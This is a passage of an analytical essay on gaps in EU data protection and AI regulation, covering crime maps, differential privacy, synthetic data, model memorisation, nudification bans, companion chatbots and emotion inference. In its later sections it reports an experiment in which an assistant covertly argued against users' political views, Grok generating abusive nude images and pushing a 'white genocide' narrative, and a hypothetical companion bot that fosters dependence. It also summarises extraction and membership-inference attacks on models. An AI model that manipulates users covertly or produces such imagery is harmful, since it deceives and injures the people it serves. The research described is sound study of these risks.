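Defenders of the present line can reply that only an officer, not a map, can stop someone, and the law already regulates officers. The police need a legal ground to search someone, border guards have to follow the Schengen Borders Code, and anyone who believes an officer acted unlawfully can complain or go to court. When the police record a person's details, a separate EU directive on data protection in law enforcement applies. Commanders have always decided where to send patrols, often using maps, and few people think a court should approve those decisions. The present line also keeps the law within limits. If every resident had a claim over her street's crime rate, Austrian Post's warning about election results would start to look reasonable.

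This reply is strong when an officer does something wrong, but much weaker when every officer behaves properly. Suppose the police stop a woman six times in a year on a street that the software ranks near the top, while her sister, who lives across town, is stopped once. Each stop had a valid reason, such as a roadside check that covered every driver, so the woman could challenge all six and lose every time. She was stopped more often than her sister because of the number of patrols, which no record of a stop will show.

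The resident is in a worse position than the woman who complained about Austrian Post, who asked for her data, saw the affinities and persuaded the authority that the company had violated her rights. The resident can ask for the records of her stops, but the street's score is probably a statement about a group, like an election analysis, and the ruling on credit statistics supports that reading. The AI Act's right to an explanation will not help her either, because it covers only decisions about individuals based on high-risk systems.

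She may have a discrimination claim if most people on the street belong to an ethnic minority, as the shopkeeper in Dupnitsa did over the electricity meters. But she would need to know how the police distribute patrols before she could bring it.

Lawmakers could regulate the map without treating the street's score as personal data or giving the residents a collective right. Annex III already covers some systems that identify nobody. The European Commission considers software high-risk if it detects how many people are hidden in a lorry and prompts border guards to check it, even if it cannot identify them. Lawmakers could add place-based crime prediction to the annex. The police could then use only prediction software whose provider had tested its accuracy and assessed its risks, and residents would not have to prove that the score was about them.

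### Evidence that would settle it

Whether that would be worthwhile depends mostly on facts. The Commission leaves these systems out because of the wording of Annex III, regardless of how well they work or what they lead the police to do.

A convincing audit would need four sets of records: the software's predictions, with times and places; the locations of patrol cars, to show whether officers followed the predictions; every stop, including those that found nothing; and a measure of crime that does not depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims. Checking accuracy alone would not be enough, because an accurate forecast could still lead to many pointless stops, and a useless one could do no harm if officers ignored it.

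The best design would be an experiment in which a police force showed officers the software's map on randomly chosen days over six months and let them plan patrols as usual on the others. Suppose stops on highly ranked streets rose from 20 to 30 a week on the days with the map, while the share that uncovered an offence fell from 15% to 10%. Officers would be stopping ten more people a week and still uncovering three offences. That would be good evidence of harm before anyone had a personal score, especially if burglaries did not fall. If neither the number of stops nor the patrol routes changed, the present line between group predictions and personal data would do residents little harm.

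At borders, an authority could compare routes without naming any traveller. It could publish how many passengers per 1,000 officers questioned on each route, before and after it began using forecasts, and how many of those passengers the officers had good reason to stop. But a system that only produces forecasts is not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act's high-risk rules do not require anyone to register it or assess its effects on passengers.

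## Whether aggregate and synthetic data remove the harm

The overstay rates used to assign border officers to one gate need not identify anybody, and nor must the accident rates used to set insurance prices. Regulators often encourage organisations to use statistics or artificial records instead of personal data. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) suggests that companies consider synthetic data before they scrape personal data from websites, and that they later replace some or all of the real data with synthetic data where feasible.

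Using aggregate or synthetic data helps prevent leakage, where someone uses a dataset to find out about a person whose record went into it. It does much less to prevent inference, where an organisation learns what is generally true of a group and applies it to people who may never have supplied any data. A hospital's published table leaks if a neighbour can recognise a patient in it. Even if the table leaks nothing, an insurer can learn from it that roofers often injure their backs and charge every roofer more.

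### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is one of the most robust protections against leakage. It works by adding random noise to a result, so that the same records could have produced many different results. A method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and for any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

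The number ε (epsilon) sets how strict the guarantee is. When ε is small, every result is almost equally likely with or without the person's records, so a reader learns very little about her that she could have kept private by leaving her records out. The EDPB makes much the same comparison in its example of the borrower John Smith.

Suppose a group of 10,000 drivers made 1,200 claims last year, at most one each, and an insurers' association wants to publish the number. Adding or removing one driver changes the count by at most one, so the association can add Laplace noise, which is usually close to zero and rarely large, with a scale of 1/ε. At an ε of 0.1, the scale is 10 and the standard deviation is about 14. The published count will be within 30 of the true count 95% of the time, and the 12% claim rate will typically move by about 0.14 percentage points.

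Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular driver made a claim. The table shows how sure the published count could make that reader, even if the reader already knows the records of the other 9,999 drivers.

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise, in claims | Highest confidence the reader could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 99.3% |

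A company that advertises differential privacy without giving its ε promises very little. Repeated releases also weaken the protection. Fifty counts about the same drivers, each with an ε of 0.1, can add up to an ε of 5.

At 0.1, every driver who contributed is well protected. But a woman who was never in the data might join the group a year later. If the average claim costs €2,000, the insurer expects to pay €240 a year for each driver in her group, compared with €160 in a group with an 8% claim rate, so it charges her €80 more. The noise would typically change that figure by about €3.

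Noise interferes with inference only when the group is small. On a street with 50 drivers and six claims, the same noise has a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. A sensible insurer would ignore the published claim rate, but a careless one might rely on it, and there is about a one in eight chance that the published rate would be 40% or more instead of the true 12%.

Murphy and Shrishak (2026), in *Protecting the ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, object that techniques like this treat privacy as a property of data instead of a right that people hold, and reduce it to confidentiality. They discuss Topics, a now retired part of Google's Privacy Sandbox, which let advertisers target people by subjects that Chrome derived from their browsing. It relied less on tracking cookies, but Google could still predict and target behaviour. The criticism is fair when applied to how companies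 use the word "privacy", but less so when applied to the mathematics of differential privacy, which was never meant to prevent inference about groups. Medical studies, for example, need such inference to learn anything about patients who did not take part.

### How synthetic data is made

The association could also publish records of 10,000 artificial drivers. It would fit a generator, a model of how age, district, type of car and claims are related in the real records, and draw new records from it. One popular kind, the generative adversarial network, trains two models against each other, one to produce fake records and the other to tell them from real ones. None of the artificial drivers exists, but about 12% of them will have made a claim, because a generator that lost this pattern would be useless to an insurer.

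Gal and Lynskey (2023), in *Synthetic Data*, classified methods of making synthetic data by their need for collected data: some transform it, some reduce the need for it, and some do not use it directly. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2025), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, keep these three groups, which they call transformed, augmented and simulated data, but argue that the maker's assumptions about the world matter at least as much as the source of the data.

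| Type | How an insurer might make it | Risk of leakage | How it can misdescribe a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed | Shift each real driver's age and mileage by a random amount | Low or high, depending on the method; worst for unusual drivers | It keeps any gaps in the real records and blurs the rest |
| Augmented | Add artificial drivers to a group with few real ones | Usually low, but higher if the group is tiny | The few real drivers may not be typical |
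| Simulated | Program artificial drivers from assumptions about age, speed and traffic | Very low | The assumptions may be wrong from the start |

Simulation is reliable when its makers know the rules, as they do for the board game Go, but nobody has comparable rules for predicting which drivers will crash.

An insurer can draw inferences about groups from all three types. Even if it trains a pricing model entirely on synthetic records of drivers, it still has to enter a real customer's details to quote her a price, and Cofone and colleagues point out that the synthetic training data does not make that step less intrusive. The GDPR at least applies to that step, but it may not apply when the insurer uses the same model to choose which districts to stop serving.

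Gal and Lynskey also worry that synthetic data could make predictions too accurate, for example by helping sellers work out the most that each customer would pay. Cofone and colleagues doubt this. Synthetic records normally contain only the features that the real ones had, so they rarely allow finer distinctions between people. They may make a company more confident in the distinctions it already draws, but advertisers probably act on those distinctions without being certain of them.

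### Attacks on synthetic datasets

The standard attack is membership inference, in which an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether the generator was trained on it. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone who learns that a person's record helped train a model on hospital data also learns that she was a patient.

Researchers can test a synthetic data generator by training it on half of a set of real records and asking an attacker which half each record came from. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. One attack, published by Boris van Breugel and colleagues in 2023, looks for places where the generator has overfitted, meaning that it reproduces particular records too closely. Suppose one of the real records describes a 19-year-old driver who owns a 1960s van. If about one in 10,000 drivers in the population fits that description,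 but 14 of the 10,000 synthetic drivers do, his record was probably in the half used for training.

An attack's average success rate can hide a high risk to a few people. If an attack is correct 90% of the time for 100 unusual drivers and 50% of the time, no better than chance, for the other 9,900, its overall rate is 50.4%, and the dataset looks safe. Cofone and colleagues warn that outliers and members of minority groups may remain identifiable when a generator keeps rare combinations of traits. They think augmented and simulated data mostly avoid the problem because the records describe hypothetical people, except when a group is small and its artificial members closely resemble the few real ones.

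Earlier work on real data shows why rare combinations are so revealing. In a 2013 study of 1.5 million Belgian phone users, four location points from a year of records were enough to single out 95% of them. In 2007, people could already be re-identified in film ratings that Netflix had released without names.

*Privacy and Synthetic Datasets*, a 2019 article, recommended combining synthetic data with differential privacy. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about any one contributor, even an unusual one, but the noise it adds reduces accuracy most for groups with few records. Synthetic data may therefore describe a minority group poorly unless its members accept a greater risk of exposure.

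*New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists the three criteria in the EDPB's draft guidelines: the data must not isolate one person's record, link to other data about the same person, or support a specific and meaningful inference about that person. According to digidata's *Anonymisation After SRB*, the draft gives no instructions on when to choose differential privacy or synthetic data. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October.

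The 12% claim rate easily passes all three criteria because it would be almost the same if any one driver were left out. The draft was not meant to prevent the €80 surcharge.

### Artificial people and false assumptions

An incorrect rate can harm a group too, and synthetic data can make an unreliable rate look reliable. Suppose the insurer has records of only 20 drivers over 75 in a rural district, four of whom made a claim. It uses them to generate 2,000 artificial drivers, 400 of whom have made a claim. If those 2,000 drivers were real, the insurer could be fairly sure that the true rate was between 18% and 22%. But it has data on only 20 real drivers, and their four claims are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 44%.

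Cofone and colleagues argue that bias in synthetic data can be worse for marginalised groups than gaps in real data. Gaps produce noisy results, which users can at least recognise as unreliable, whereas a dataset enlarged with synthetic data hides the problem. Their example is Amazon's abandoned recruitment software, which learned from past CVs to prefer men. Amazon could have added artificial CVs from successful women, but it would have had to decide what those CVs looked like. The women it had already hired were a poor guide if biased hiring had determined which women were chosen.

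In *Real Risks of Fake Data*, Whitney and Norman (2024) found similar problems with artificial faces, which developers use to train and test facial recognition. They call the result "diversity-washing". Microsoft's FaceSynthetics dataset contains 100,000 faces made from 511 scans of real people, or almost 200 faces per scan. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and some other groups had fewer. Software can change the hair, clothing and expression on those 30 faces any number of times without adding another Black man's face.

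One of the two researchers had also built a test dataset with a commercial face generator. With race set to random, the software generated mostly white men and women. The dataset looked diverse because it had equal numbers of men and women, but it had no variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people or Black women. A company's facial recognition system could pass a test on such faces and still misidentify people in the missing groups. Whitney and Norman do not measure how often this problem occurs, but their cases show that the size of a synthetic dataset is a poor guide to whom it represents.

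### Synthetic data and consent

Whitney and Norman also worry that synthetic data can help a company get around consent. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies, among them the photo app Everalbum and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, delete data they collected deceptively, along with the models they trained on it. The threat is serious because a model may be worth far more than any likely fine.

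Suppose a company collects a million photos without proper consent, trains a generator on them, produces five million artificial faces and trains its recognition software only on those. To order the software deleted, the FTC would have to trace it back through the artificial faces and the generator to the photos, using records that the company may not have kept. If the artificial faces came from a few low-detail scans instead, the FTC might find no missing consent, even though the software would recognise the same people in the street.

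In the EU, the company could not avoid data protection law this early, because making synthetic data from personal data is itself processing and needs a legal basis. But Cofone and colleagues note that the people concerned may lose legal protection once the transformation is good enough. A regulator could fine the company for how it used the photos and still have no GDPR claim over artificial faces that are truly anonymous. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's purpose limitation for models would close this gap, because the limits on the photos would also apply to any model the company trained on them.

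### Whether a model contains personal data

Developers can also delete the training records and keep only the model's weights, the numbers it learned from them, but models sometimes memorise passages word for word. According to KC and colleagues, this is more likely with rare or repeated passages, and attackers extract more from larger models and with longer prompts. Researchers recovered hundreds of passages, including names and contact details, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and later extracted text from commercial chatbots on a much larger scale.

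European regulators have disagreed about whether language models store personal data. *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) in July 2024, argued that they don't. A model breaks text into tokens, which are usually shorter than words. It would split the name Mia Müller into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learn only that "ller" often follows "Mü" in certain contexts. The commissioner considered this a fact about language, not about anyone called Mia Müller. The paper contrasted it with an exam script or a vehicle number, whose function is to point to a person or her property. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

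The commissioner also played down extraction attacks, arguing that they take skill and money, that some may be illegal, and that the attacker needs the original training data to check whether the model has repeated something or made it up. The CJEU counts a person as identifiable only if they can be identified by lawful means without disproportionate effort, so on this view the attacks prove little about whether people can be identified from a model. The GDPR would still apply to the training and to anything a chatbot says about a person.

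The argument about tokens would also imply that a medical file is not personal data, since its individual letters do not relate to anybody either. The file is personal data because of how the letters are arranged. The argument about effort is stronger, but it depends on the model and the attacker. Someone who gets a phone number out of a chatbot can check it by calling, without seeing any training data.

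Five months later, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) addressed the Irish regulator's question of whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The board replied that regulators must decide case by case, and that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a model's parameters. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood is "insignificant" that someone could extract their personal data directly or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident.

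Regulators should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people. A model that anyone can download therefore needs more testing than one that only a company's employees can use. Developers have to document how they chose their sources, reduced the personal data in them and tested the model's resistance to attack. A model built to reproduce personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never qualify as anonymous.

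Later publications have moved further from Hamburg's position. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such models are personal data, and notes that models with more capacity memorise more of the personal data they are trained on. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, stated in July 2025 that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim, and opened a consultation on how to address this. The EDPB's 2026 draft on anonymisation follows the relative approach of EDPS v SRB, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains. A developer might therefore reasonably call a model anonymous while it stays on the company's servers, but have to reassess that before publishing it.

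If a model retains personal data from unlawful training, a company that wants to use it should first assess how the developer trained it. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* warns that such checks would take considerable effort. If the developer has made the model anonymous and using it involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to its use, and the unlawful training should not affect that use. The developer may still face a penalty for the training but could keep the model, whereas the FTC might have ordered its deletion.

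None of this helps the woman who pays €80 more for car insurance. A pricing model with 20 coefficients, fitted to 10,000 drivers, is too small to memorise their records, so Hamburg and the EDPB would probably both call it anonymous. The EDPB recognises that developers often design models to make inferences about people outside the training data, but its anonymity test covers only people in that data. Even if a regulator decided that a large language model contained personal data, the people whose data it had memorised would have rights over that data, but others it could make predictions about would not.

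### Testing, recording and regulating use

The least controversial remedy is to make developers attack their own generators and models before release. They should report the success rate for the people most at risk, such as the 19-year-old with the van, as well as the average. A developer that relies on differential privacy should publish its ε and count every release towards it. These tests are worth requiring, but they only measure leakage, so the insurer's 20-coefficient model would pass easily.

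Testing whether synthetic data describes a group correctly is harder. The insurer made its 2,000 artificial older drivers because it had data on so few real ones, so it has little to compare them with. To test them, it would have to collect more data or wait several years for claims. Until then, it should at least disclose that it generated the whole group from data on 20 people.

Cofone and colleagues would make this kind of disclosure a general rule. Anyone who has to explain where their data came from would also have to state the assumptions behind any synthetic part of it. An auditor who read that the insurer had treated 20 drivers as typical of their district could challenge the price at once. Such records take little effort to keep, and they would help an authority like the FTC trace a model back to the photos used to train it. A customer with a right to know why she was charged more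 would still need an explanation, and the records would not address the harm from a rate that is accurate.

Only a duty that applies to how data is used would help her there. Gal and Lynskey point out that rules against deception or biased decisions already apply to the outcome, whether the data behind it is real or synthetic. A similar rule could require insurers to justify any large surcharge based on a group, even if every record they used was synthetic. Cofone and colleagues agree that regulating harmful uses directly may make the most sense, but they would also keep the duties about provenance. That seems right, because a regulator can hardly judge an insurer's justification without knowing how the insurer made its data.

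KC and colleagues give an example in which such a duty would matter even though the data is personal throughout. National law allows a cancer survivor not to tell insurers about her illness. She talks to a chatbot about her fear that the cancer will return, and later asks it to help with an insurance form. Because of its memory feature, the chatbot mentions regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. Nobody repeats her diagnosis, and each step is lawful under the example's assumptions. A check for leaked records would find nothing, but a rule against using signs of a past cancer to set premiums could still protect her.

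Lawmakers who write rules on use must also decide whether an accurate prediction is harmful at all. If the 12% and 8% groups were the same size and the insurer had to ignore the difference between them, it would charge everyone enough to cover €200 in expected claims. Drivers in the first group would pay €40 less than now, and drivers in the second €40 more. Many countries already accept this in health insurance, where sick people would otherwise struggle to afford cover. The case for it in car insurance is weaker if the higher rate reflects how people drive, and stronger if it mostly reflects the roads they have to use.

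## Whether lists of uses can keep up with general-purpose AI

A car insurer's pricing model does one job, so a lawmaker can regulate it by naming that job. A general-purpose assistant can price a risk, rank job applicants, keep a lonely person company or alter a photograph, and its provider may not have anticipated many of the things people ask it to do. The AI Act's main duties still depend largely on a list of uses and on what the provider intends the system to do.

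### The intended-purpose rule

Suppose a company sells an assistant that "helps with any task", and an employer pastes in 200 CVs and asks for the best ten. Annex III lists the selection of job applicants as a high-risk use. But the manual and the advertising never mention recruitment, so the provider could argue that its assistant has no listed purpose and is not high-risk.

The European Commission rejects this argument in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use, the Commission would treat the intended purpose as including the uses in Annex III, especially those that are feasible and foreseeable. Terms of service that forbid using the system for recruitment would not help a provider whose product page shows a manager sorting CVs. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all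 the provider's materials.

Providers can either accept the high-risk duties or write exclusions that they keep to. If a provider really excludes recruitment and an employer uses the system to sort CVs anyway, the employer has changed the system's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. A firm with 30 staff would then have to document the accuracy of a model it cannot inspect. The AI Omnibus requires the original provider to give such a firm documents and technical access, unless the provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The same exclusion therefore frees the provider from the duties and from helping the firm that takes them on.

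A court might not accept the Commission's reading. The Act treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, but the Commission relies partly on foreseeability to decide what the intended purpose includes. A provider could argue that not mentioning recruitment doesn't mean it intended its system to be used for recruitment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle the question.

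Even if the Court agreed with the Commission, the rule would cover only uses already listed in Annex III. The chatbot that words a landlord's advertisement to discourage families would still not be regulated for doing so, because no area on the list covers that harm.

### Nudification as a test of delay

Nudification apps turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude. One called DeepNude appeared in June 2019, almost two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In September 2023, girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys they knew were sharing fake nudes of them. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, cites a Der Spiegel report that people made such images of girls and young women at more than 500 South Korean schools and universities in 2024. The AI Act, adopted that year, dealt with deepfakes by requiring labels, which do little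 for a girl whose classmates already know the picture is fake.

By 2025, tools for generating nude images of people without their consent had become a business. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading websites in October 2025, and more than 25,000 advertisements for such tools on Meta's services that year. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps in the Apple and Google stores specifically aimed at making nudes, while Indicator reported that the tools often had apps there. The findings may differ partly because an app sold as a photo editor can also make nudes.

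Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, its built-in general-purpose chatbot, could also make real people in photos appear undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate of at least 23,000 child abuse images that Grok produced and users spread on X. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* dates the scandal to January 2026, while Vergnolle says it started in late 2025.

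Under the two-question test, this was only a partial gap. None of the AI Act's lists included undressing people, but the GDPR applied because a photo of a real woman is personal data. Regulators opened investigations into X almost at once under both the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*. The Commission had already fined X €120 million under the DSA in early December for transparency violations (Agerpres, 2026). Child abuse material was also a crime in every EU country.

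About 50 members of the European Parliament still asked the Commission for a ban in mid-January. Michael McNamara, one of the two members in charge of the AI Omnibus, said there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law" (Euronews, 2026).

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) gives better reasons than perception. Existing EU rules apply only after the harm has occurred, rely on victims to find and report sexual deepfakes, and put their strongest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the material is on small sites that are often offshore. No EU rule sets a fixed deadline for removal, whereas the United States and the United Kingdom now require it within 48 hours. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to sexual deepfakes, including about one in six of the women. "Linked" is a broad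 term here, because only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 were named on pages that put an AI tool next to their biography or portrait.

The two bans took effect on 2 December 2026. How long the law took depends on where one starts counting.

| Starting point | Date | Full months until the bans applied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepNude appears | June 2019 | 89 |
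| The Almendralejo case | September 2023 | 38 |
| Legislators sign the AI Act without a ban | June 2024 | 29 |
| The Grok scandal | Around the new year, 2026 | 11 |
| The AI Omnibus is published | July 2026 | 4 |

Eleven months is fast for EU legislation, but close to a best case. The victims were easy to picture, hardly anybody defended the practice, and a bill to amend the AI Act had been before Parliament since November. The Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The response to a harm that caused no scandal would look more like the first two rows of the table.

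### What the two bans cover

One ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. The GDPR does not apply to an image of a child who does not exist, because the image does not relate to a real person. The new ban fills this gap between the two laws, although criminal law already covered such images.

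Both bans apply to general-purpose systems, since they also cover foreseeable results that a provider fails to prevent. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably make the forbidden output less likely. A provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

The European Union's ban leaves out partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. AlgorithmWatch notes that Grok's images included people in underwear or swimsuits. The ban may therefore not cover some of the pictures that caused the scandal preceding it.

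NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten largest nudification sites were still online on the day the ban began, citing research by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation for Green members of the European Parliament. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only one that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law.

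The ban has applied for only one day, which is too short to judge enforcement. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and an online form for complaints. The Commission also used the DSA to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep these tools off their services. These requests may achieve more than the fines, since an anonymous operator outside Europe can ignore a fine but still needs customers to find its site. The ban also gives app stores and search engines less reason to hesitate to remove these tools, because it makes the tools themselves unlawful.

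### The person who makes the request

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act puts duties on most of the people who use these tools. The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". The AI Act excludes people whose use is personal and non-professional from its definition of a deployer, its term for the user of a system. A 15-year-old who uses a nudification app on a classmate's photo therefore does not break the AI Act's new ban on use, and he probably does not break the GDPR either if he keeps the picture to himself.

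Without the exemptions, someone who kept a list of friends' birthdays would need a legal basis for it. But the exemptions have limits. In Lindqvist, the CJEU held that a Swedish church volunteer could not rely on the household exemption after she put information about her colleagues on a public web page. The boy would likewise lose it if he posted the picture on X. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires countries to make it a crime, by June 2027, to create such images and make them publicly accessible where this is likely to cause serious harm. Showing the picture to three friends might not count as making it publicly accessible.

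The exemptions also matter for text. A jealous husband can paste his wife's messages into an assistant and ask whether she is planning to leave him. Both laws exempt him as a private user. The GDPR still applies to companies that supply the means for household processing, including the assistant's provider, but the provider knows nothing about the wife and cannot tell her what has happened.

In practice, the duties therefore fall on providers. This works for Grok, whose owner can change the system quickly, but it works badly for a model that anyone can download. The provider of an open model can train it to refuse before release, but a user with some technical skill may be able to remove that training, and the ban covers only results that people can get without "significant technical modification". After that, enforcement is possible only against the user, and this is mostly left to the police.

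### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend or partner. Suppose a 40-year-old man who lives alone talks to one for four hours a day. When he logs off, it tells him it misses him, and over a year he stops seeing his only two friends. Nobody has leaked his data or lied to him about what the chatbot is.

His messages are personal data, and some of them probably reveal his health or sex life, so the company needs a valid legal ground to process them and has to keep them secure. Italy's regulator has already fined the maker of Replika, a companion app, under the GDPR. But his complaint is about his relationship with the chatbot, and the GDPR regulates only the records of it. A company could get proper consent, store everything safely, answer every access request and still design the chatbot to keep him talking.

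Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, does not include companionship. The Act requires the provider to tell the user that he is talking to a machine, but he already knows that. Article 5 bans manipulative techniques that seriously impair people's decisions and cause significant harm, and a regulator might use it against a chatbot that begs users not to leave. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is harder to use, because although a lonely child would have one of the vulnerabilities it names, a lonely man with a good job does not clearly have any.

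The intended-purpose rule could place fewer duties on a companion app than on a general assistant, even though the companion app is more likely to cause emotional dependence. If a general assistant counts as high-risk because its provider never limited its use, the provider has to manage the risks that arise from its intended purpose. That purpose would be almost anything, so the provider might have to consider emotional dependence as well as biased recruitment. A company that sells only a companion app would have no such duty, because the app's purpose is specific and is not on the list of high-risk uses.

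California has regulated companion chatbots as a named use since January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and must remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The law defines these chatbots partly by whether they can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it exempts some purely commercial tools. A list of uses can evidently include one defined by what a system can do. But California's rules deal with the most dangerous moments, and they require much less for the man of 40, whose trouble builds up over a year.

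### Emotion inferred from text

Suppose two customers of an energy company are worried about a bill. One says so by phone, and the other types the same words into a chat window. Software rates both as "desperate" and offers each an expensive payment plan.

Under the AI Act, an emotion recognition system infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. If the software uses the caller's tone of voice, Annex III covers it and the company has to tell her about it. If it uses only the other customer's words, neither rule applies. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices make the same distinction for typing, treating keystroke rhythm as biometric data but not the text itself.

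The GDPR applies to both customers, because the company has recorded a judgement about each of them. In the test, this is another case where only data protection law applies, unless a different entry on the list covers it. If an employer used the same software to evaluate its staff's messages, it would be monitoring their behaviour, which Annex III lists under employment. The ban on emotion recognition at work would still not apply.

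Treating voices and faces differently from text has some justification. People choose their words but have much less control over their tone or facial expressions, and the science of reading emotion from faces is doubtful. But the distinction made more sense when software was bad at understanding text. A modern language model can detect distress in a typed complaint even if nobody built it to detect emotion, and people often tell chatbots plainly how they feel.

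Neither data protection law nor AI regulation covers the case when nobody stores the individual scores. An energy company could calculate the average level of distress in messages from each postcode and advertise its expensive payment plan where the average is highest. The averages identify no one, provided enough people wrote in, and advertising payment plans is not a listed use.

### Political persuasion by a general assistant

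In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. This was easy to notice, but a company that wanted to influence opinion could have its assistant favour one side only when a subject came up naturally.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether an AI assistant could covertly change users' political views. They built a working assistant and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks. One group's assistant secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever it could without arousing suspicion. The other two groups had a normal assistant. At the end,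 people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

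The covert assistant had few opportunities to persuade. Over the eight weeks, 40% of its users never had a conversation in which basic income came up. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it was about 0.06 standard deviations per person, only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The instructions do not seem to have been the problem. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that had similar instructions, and the participants' attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations.

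This is the best evidence so far on covert persuasion in ordinary use, and it is fairly reassuring. After five weeks only a third of the users had come across the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Three weeks later, 60% had. That is less reassuring, because a company that controls the assistant usually controls the home page too, and could use both for years. The study also covered only one policy, which few Americans have strong views about.

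Whether the GDPR applies to the slant depends on how the company produces it. The assistant in the experiment had to know each user's political opinions, which the GDPR specially protects. A European company would normally need explicit consent to use them this way, which it could not get in secret. An assistant that pushed the same opinion on everyone would not need any information about the user to do so, though the GDPR would still cover the chat records.

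Annex III lists systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It would cover a system intended to change minds about basic income only if the issue were on a ballot. The intended-purpose rule is also weakest here, because a company that secretly slants its assistant will not disclose this in its sales material. Article 5's ban on manipulation covers hidden techniques, but a regulator would have to show that they were likely to cause significant harm, and an estimated one-point shift in opinion that may be zero is poor evidence of that.

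Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to put customers off. If they are right, this harm suits a list better than the others, since an inspector can find an assistant that openly campaigns. The DSA may help with assistants built into the largest platforms and search engines. The European Commission announced a consultation on updating its advice to those companies for generative AI in *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*.

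### Capability as the trigger

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply regardless of how the models are used. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers must also document the model and give information to companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source and has no systemic risk. If a model has systemic risk, its provider must also test it (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

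The Act classifies a model as having systemic risk based on its capabilities. It presumes that these are high enough if training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can designate other models using criteria such as the number of users. A 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, requires signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

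| Harm | Is the information about an identifiable person? | Is the use listed or banned? | Do the systemic-risk duties reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing a real person | Yes | Since December 2026 | Seldom, because small models can do it |
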